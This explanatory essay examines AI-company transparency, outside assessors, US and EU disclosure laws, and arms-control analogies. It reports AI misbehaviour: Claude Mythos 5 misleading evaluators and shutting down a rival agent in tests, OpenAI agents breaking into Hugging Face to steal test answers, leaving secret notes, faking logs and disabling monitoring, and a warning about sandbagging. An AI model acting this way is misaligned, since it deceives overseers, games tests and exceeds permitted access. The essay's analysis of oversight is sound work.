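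OpenAI's terms also limit how assessors can use what employees tell them. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which is better than silence. These terms protect the company from rumours, but they also give it some control over the most useful kind of evidence about how people make decisions.

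The case for allowing delays is stronger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if the assessors have found a way to defeat a safeguard. It is harder to justify if they have found that executives ignored their own policy, since no attacker could exploit that.

Anthropic offers its best terms only to METR. Other evaluators start with more restrictive terms, which limit them to narrow investigations and require approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms. Even METR's terms are recent. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October,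 and that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

Assessors' independence is another weakness at both companies. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet it and Accenture, a consulting firm that is one of those evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI says that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. Even so, six companies have told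 the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly shows how much an outsider can establish from documents alone. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In February it had called the risk "very low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 gave evaluators a misleading impression of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

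Anthropic makes claims about hidden capabilities and known misalignment, and also considers misalignment it may have missed. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects it to cause little harm. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.

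Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

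METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk, whatever its goals. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

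An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on accurate capability tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the risk report's warning that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in an assessment. The withheld examples are also a problem, because someone who read only the public report would have formed a better opinion of the monitoring than METR did.

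METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research, including extensive private data. The publication terms had also improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know if they are missing something important.

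Outsiders can learn more about a safeguard by attacking it than by reading about it. METR lists two three-week exercises of this kind in 2026, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. At OpenAI, the testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A company's statement that it monitors its agents is a soft disclosure, and these testers checked it more thoroughly than outsiders usually check a compute figure.

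### When a decision is easier to check than a number

METR's staff at Anthropic can now follow a release decision from the inside, but the company doesn't normally tell them the architecture of its models, presumably including the parameter count, one of the simplest hard facts about a model. Anthropic also treats compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so the public has no official total to compare with estimates. An outside evaluator may therefore be able to verify how Anthropic decided to release a model without knowing the model's size.

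The company chooses these limits, but it can't remove some of the limits on checking soft disclosures. Anthropic could show METR its parameter count tomorrow, but it could not show anyone what its executives would do if a competitor were about to overtake the company while its safeguards were inadequate, because the executives may not know themselves. Podvig's objection about future intentions applies as much here as to nuclear weapons.

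Past decisions are a partial substitute. An assessor can find out whether the safety team had the time it was promised in the framework, whether executives read the evidence, and whether they overruled anyone. If executives followed the procedure even when it was to the company's disadvantage, outsiders have some reason to expect the same next time. According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four initial assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The closest is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

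## What regulators require and how they use it

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors in voluntarily, so they could set the terms. A government can compel disclosure by law, and what it should ask for depends on how it plans to use the information. Officials have four main uses for it: deciding which companies a law covers, preparing for new capabilities, judging a company's conduct, and setting standards.

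Hard figures are best for deciding whom a law covers, because a company can compare its training compute or revenue with a fixed limit. To prepare for a new model, a government needs hard figures on the training run's size and end date, and soft disclosures about what the developer expects the model to be able to do. Officials rely mainly on soft disclosures to judge a company's conduct, because they need a stated promise to compare with what the company did. Standards come mostly from comparing companies' frameworks and test methods.

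### The main rules and their status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, asked for both hard and soft transparency. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), its main demands were that developers tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

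The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the most use of hard figures. Developers of general-purpose models must document the number of parameters, the training compute and the training time, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which has developers of these larger models write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable let the European Commission impose fines from August 2026.

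The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new release, covering basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. SB 53 therefore uses a hard figure, the amount of training compute, to decide which companies must make soft disclosures, but it doesn't require them to disclose that figure.

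New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's law more closely, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports. New York gives companies less time to report incidents than California does, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

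The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

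| Rule and status | Hard items | Soft items | Recipient | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training activities, holders of the weights | Red-team results | Federal government | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly genetic data | None in the order |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Parameters, training compute, training time | Risk assessments; under the code, a framework and model reports | AI Office; public for the training-data summary | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
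| SB 53 (in force) | Release date, languages, types of output | Framework, risk summaries, critical incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Company identity | Same framework and reports as California, critical incidents | Public; state regulators | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
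| White House accord (voluntary) | None among the announced deadlines | Safety teams, internal controls | Outside auditors | Six named companies | None |

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million under European law and $1 million per violation under California law. California's fines apply only to companies above the revenue limit, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under SB 53 but can't be fined for neglecting them.

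The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as "aimed at limiting state AI regulation". The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state laws. Congress had already rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a second attempt to pass one through a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California was still applying SB 53 in November 2026. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that validly overrides it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict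 federal rule on incident reports.

### Deciding whom a law covers

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but it is convenient for legislators because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. SB 53 covers a developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past the law's compute threshold, so the developer's duties can begin before the model exists.

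The law also specifies that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the law applies. The definition does not mention distillation. If the developer instead uses 9 × 10^25 for a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 for a student that learns from it, the combined compute is the same, but on a plain reading neither model exceeds the threshold.

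Capable models can also fall well below California's threshold for training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount. As training methods improve, more models of a given capability will fall below any fixed threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, called thresholds imperfect but necessary. It recommended that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value, and gave a model's number of users as another possible metric. SB 53 partly follows this advice. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

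Verification is currently the weaker point. Companies do not have to report their compute, and Epoch AI's least precise estimates can be wrong by a factor of 31. This matters mainly for companies near the limit, which could privately decide that the law doesn't apply to them and say nothing, since the richest developers' newest models are probably far above it. Requiring companies to give the state a single compute figure in confidence would fix most of this with little burden.

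### Preparing for new capabilities

Officials can use a threshold to identify which companies to watch, but it gives them little warning of upcoming models. Belfield points out that governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. He proposes that companies share eight things before a large training run. To decide who should receive this information, he starts from the commitments that companies made in Seoul, which call for public disclosure unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Even then, companies should give the fuller version to trusted actors such as their home governments.

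| Information before training | Kind | Use to a government | Belfield's view of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Hard | Schedule testing and prepare public services | Weigh public benefit against commercial harm |
| Expected compute | Hard | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Weigh, as above |
| Description of the data | Mixed | Spot risks, such as from biological sequences | Weigh, as above |
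| Expected capability and risk level | Soft | Prepare for particular dangers | Weigh, as above |
| Plans for monitoring during training | Soft | Check that the company would notice a surprise | Public, without details that help attackers |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the cluster | Hard | Know who is training models, and where | Government only, where publication would raise the risk |
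| Security measures | Soft | Help protect the run from theft and sabotage | Public for whether security is sufficient; government for details |
| Evaluators, with their resources and time | Soft | Compare the plan with what happened | Public |

Belfield argues that none of this would be a heavy burden, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. His argument is convincing about the burden but less so about secrecy. The first four items are the most useful for predicting a model's abilities, but he says only that the benefits and the commercial harm "must be weighed against one another". A regulator would have to weigh them, and companies would push for confidentiality.

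Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a stricter division in which only governments would receive details of compute, architecture and training methods. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. They admit that the categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model can also make it more capable.

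No American law currently requires Belfield's kind of advance warning. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model. The EU comes closer by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold.

Reports at release will also miss any model that a company never releases. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, mainly to preserve their lead and save scarce computing power. A fifth expected public release. If the half who expected internal use are right, the most valuable warning SB 53 requires may be the regular, non-public summary of risks from that use.

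### The incident that California's law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the test answers. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret notes, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

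SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The definition explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
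- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so most of the list does not apply. The clause on deception might, because the agents falsified logs. The clause exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is debatable. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

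New York will require notice within 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable event is much the same, as the excerpts in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* show. The faster deadline therefore does not help with events outside that definition.

The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators in. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies have disclosed similar incidents since, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An incident rule is most useful when a company would prefer to delay disclosure, so the narrow definition is a serious weakness.

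State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and nobody can test his claim, but outside auditors with a legal right of access would at least not have needed an invitation from OpenAI.

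There is little public evidence on whether companies obey the rest of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and state law exempts both from public records requests. The office's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

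### Judging conduct against published promises

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding. The developer can be fined for breaking its framework or for making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like the one Google DeepMind made in 2025, when it loosened its research threshold, would now need a published justification.

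However, the reason does not have to be a good one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. California can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so a developer that writes "we may consider a pause" gives prosecutors almost nothing to enforce.

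SB 53 also lets companies redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The unredacted text could be important if an investigation starts later.

The first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Under SB 53 he could seek only a fine, so the older laws are more attractive even where both might apply.

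The case shows how officials use soft disclosures as evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the company's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

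OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory faces. No court has tested the allegations. But OpenAI's candour helped the state build its case, so lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, but it does not require them to disclose incidents outside its narrow definition.

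Bonta has also had trouble getting information that OpenAI did not volunteer. His office subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The office told the Los Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

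### The case for telling the public

California's lawmakers built SB 53 largely on the approach that Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies should describe their own practices because they know the most about their models, and outsiders should get the means to check those descriptions. According to the report, governments in particular need this information to buy AI systems responsibly, design better policy, and direct limited enforcement resources at the right companies.

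The report also argues that much of the information should be public. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have too few people to find everything themselves. Competitors already know some of what companies keep from the public, so publishing it would do those companies little competitive harm. As a warning, the report cites the oil company ExxonMobil, whose scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while its public statements described such projections as uncertain.

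One objection is that this amounts to "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or repair harm. They respond that public disclosure lets the press, researchers and civil society put pressure on a company alongside the government, and that officials should plan in advance how they will analyse the information and act on it.

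California's first year provides more evidence that outsiders can find problems in published frameworks than that the state can act on what it learns. Outsiders, including Stelling and colleagues and Zinner, have found weakened promises and inconsistencies in the frameworks. But when the state heard about the Hugging Face attack, its reporting law provided no way to respond, so officials had to open an investigation under other powers and start planning new legislation.

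The report also notes that the US Constitution protects companies from some compelled speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is "highly subjective". A training compute figure fits the first description well, but a company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is much closer to the second. The soft disclosures on which SB 53 depends may therefore be more open to a court challenge than the figures it leaves out.

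### Reporting or fixed limits

The AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. Their most common proposals were mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more visibility into models used inside companies, and continued human oversight.

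Their reasons were mostly practical. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is supposed to prevent, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. A limit set too early could stop harmless work. One participant wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

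This is modest evidence. The researchers interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and these were not a random sample. A single author grouped the answers into themes, and an AI system sorted participants into categories. The interviews also took place before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed some minds. Reporting rules also have the problem of definition, because a government has to specify which events companies must report. California's precise definition of a critical incident did not cover the most alarming incident of the year.

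*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, treats disclosure as preparation for stronger rules. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too soon may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Company reports are meant to supply the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* also lists several choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

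On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of safety frameworks, and a means of shutting models down. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Several of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed. The state published its recommendations in November, but they are not yet law. They include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

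Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Officials would use soft disclosures to decide whether a company may proceed, so a weak risk assessment would have immediate consequences.

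Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors. The objection has some merit because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gives METR access, and a rival that does neither would have to build those systems from scratch. But the waiting period and the power to block training would most restrict whoever has the strongest models, which includes Anthropic. The effect on smaller companies depends on the threshold: a revenue limit like California's would exempt most of them, while a rule that covered every developer would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

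### Whether agencies can interpret what they receive

A more practical objection is that agencies lack the staff to understand these disclosures. Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. They call the combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop, which will take considerable time and talent.

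The choice of agencies partly supports the objection. California sends incident reports to an emergency management office, and New York will send them to its financial regulator. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that Bonta planned to hire one AI expert and some "investigative technologists". Even the three specialists who investigated the Hugging Face attack used AI agents for much of their analysis.

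Agencies can recruit, although they compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify*, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on it and co-led the California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on it, has joined OpenAI.

How much the shortage of expertise matters depends on the disclosure. An official needs little expertise to see that a company has published no framework or that its declared compute exceeds a limit. Public frameworks also have many readers outside government, some of whom know more about AI than any state agency does. In the Hugging Face case, hiring more engineers would not have removed the obstacles that officials described, which were a narrow legal definition and a company that would not answer their questions.

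The objection is strongest for confidential soft disclosures. Suppose a company tells the Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary that its agents sometimes evade monitoring, but that it considers the remaining risk low. An official could not respond sensibly without knowing how the company tested the monitoring, what the agents could access, and which follow-up question would expose a weak argument. Journalists and academics can't help because they can't see the summary. SB 53 also restricts access within the office to staff with a specific need to know, which protects the company's secrets but leaves very few people who could notice a problem.

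## What rival companies and states learn

Competitors and foreign governments also read what developers publish. A company may use the information to catch up, and a hostile state may use it to plan a theft, an attack or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out when fears of this kind make an agreement between states impossible.

### The transparency-security trade-off

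Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals that agreed to such limits could often reach the same political settlement and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider it incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

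An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns about its defences. An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough at catching cheating that the monitored state would rather comply (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

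Coe and Vaynman's model is a repeated bargaining game, but a simpler version with invented numbers is enough to show how the conditions can conflict. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect cheating. The monitored state gains 6 units if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if inspectors catch it, so it will comply if:

4p ≥ 6(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.6

The agreement is worth 5 units to the monitoring state. More thorough inspections also reveal more military secrets, and this state could gain 10p by abandoning the agreement and exploiting them. It will keep the agreement only if:

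10p ≤ 5, which means p ≤ 0.5

One state needs p, the chance of detection, to be at least 60 per cent, but the other's secrets are safe only if p is at most 50 per cent. No value of p satisfies both, so they make no agreement, even though both would be better off with one. Small changes to the situation can make an agreement possible.

| Change to the example | Lowest workable p | Highest workable p | Agreement possible? |
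|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | No |
| Inspectors use equipment that exposes less, so the secrets are worth only 6p | 60% | 83% | Yes |
| The treaty allows some weapons, so successful cheating gains only 3 | 43% | 50% | Yes, narrowly |
| Satellites alone give a 60% chance of detection | 60% | No limit, because no inspectors enter | Yes |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. They expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for sites that also hold other secrets.

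### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors had to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On tapes that came to light later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

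Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing that Britain could help defend it.

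The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. This corresponds to the second row of the table.

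These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the arms races also had other causes. Their claim about Iraq is the least secure. They write that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but an American government that already wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade.

### Why governments stay ambiguous

States also keep secrets when no treaty is at stake. In their paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, Oliker and colleagues explain that a state must reveal something to deter an attack, because its adversary has to believe that it can and would retaliate. But a weaker country gains nothing by publishing its numbers, as Beijing also argues. A stronger one may hide a capability so that others can't steal it, copy it or find a defence against it.

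Governments similarly weigh how much to reveal about their intentions. A government that says exactly what would provoke it also tells its adversaries what they can do without provoking it, so it may prefer them to worry about "pink and grey lines" as well as red ones. It may even leave its allies unsure whether it would protect them, in case a firm promise makes them reckless.

Oliker and colleagues argue that ambiguity can keep the peace if it leads adversaries to overestimate a state's strength and resolve, but can cause escalation if they underestimate them. Iraq fits the first claim less well, because the United States overestimated its weapons programmes and invaded largely to end them.

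An AI developer that has fallen behind also has reason to hide a small stock of chips, since customers and investors might leave if they knew. But a low training compute figure can be a sign of strength, because a company that gets a good model from little compute must have efficient methods.

### What a rival company could learn

Competitors can combine a compute figure with public test scores to judge how good a developer's methods are. Suppose a company needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a score, and a competitor declares that it reached the same score with only 10^26. The company learns that a threefold saving is possible, though not how to achieve it. If the competitor also publishes its parameter count and the number of training tokens, the company can see how the competitor divided its compute between model size and data, which is a small part of the training method. Competitors can also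 use training dates to estimate when a developer's next product will arrive, and chip numbers to estimate how large it could be.

Rivals can also misread a figure. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Reports said DeepSeek had trained R1 for under $6 million. That figure probably came from the cost DeepSeek published for another of its models, V3, which covered training alone. Anyone who took it as the full cost of catching up with American companies would have underestimated the work involved.

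A safety framework contains little that helps a competitor build a model, but it can help the competitor plan. If a company knows when a rival has promised to delay a release, it knows when it might win over the rival's customers. Capability forecasts are more sensitive. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automating research. Every competitor learned from this that a leading developer believed AI was about to double the pace of progress, or already had. A competitor that agreed would have a strong reason to automate its own research sooner. A soft disclosure can therefore intensify a race more than a published FLOP count can, even without revealing technical secrets.

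### What a rival state could learn

A hostile government cares less about market share than about how quickly its rival could build something dangerous and where that work is vulnerable. At the speed DeepSeek's staff measured, a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A government that knew its rival had that many in connected data centres would expect almost no warning of a training run that size.

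Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. The monitors might ask about chip inventories, how the chips are connected, and how heavily the operators use them. The answers could reveal a country's bottlenecks and which facilities do national-security work. Patterns of outages might show how reliable the country's computing is. Even brief, regular confirmations that a laboratory had stayed within the rules could reveal the timing of its experiments.

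The locations of data centres and chip factories are the most obviously dangerous information to disclose. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a state might attack these sites if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. Safety frameworks can also help an attacker. Anthropic does not promise security that would keep out teams backed by leading states, so a foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that it may be able to steal the company's model weights.

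| Disclosure | What a rival company could infer | What a rival state could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How efficient the developer's methods are | How large a training run the country can manage |
| Chip numbers, use and outages | The possible size of the next model | Speed of mobilisation, bottlenecks, likely military sites |
| Training dates | When the next product will arrive | When theft or sabotage would do most damage |
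| Safety framework | When the developer might hold a model back | Which attackers its security may not stop |
| Capability forecast | Which abilities are worth pursuing now | How soon the balance of power might change |

Accurate information about each other can also make rival states safer. Americans in the 1950s built more weapons because they wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead in bombers and missiles. A government that can see how much compute its rival uses has less reason to prepare for a superintelligence project that does not exist.

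### Sharing safety information but not performance

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early attempt to separate reassuring information from dangerous information, made at a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held with people from other AI companies, universities and think tanks. The participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, watermarks for AI-generated content, joint attacks on models to find weaknesses, tabletop exercises, and shared datasets and tests.

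Their main idea was that research on making models safer differs enough from research on making them perform better that rivals can share the safety research and keep the performance research private. A system card, for example, can describe a model's abilities and limits without the details someone would need to copy it. The idea has worked fairly well in public, where system cards are now routine. But the two kinds of research cannot always be separated, and Kolt and colleagues admit the same problem with a similar division of their own.

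Shoker and colleagues also noted that rivals would struggle to check the cards. A card often describes the original model, while outsiders can use only a version with added safety training. A hostile state might also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. The participants recommended backing up the cards with joint testing.

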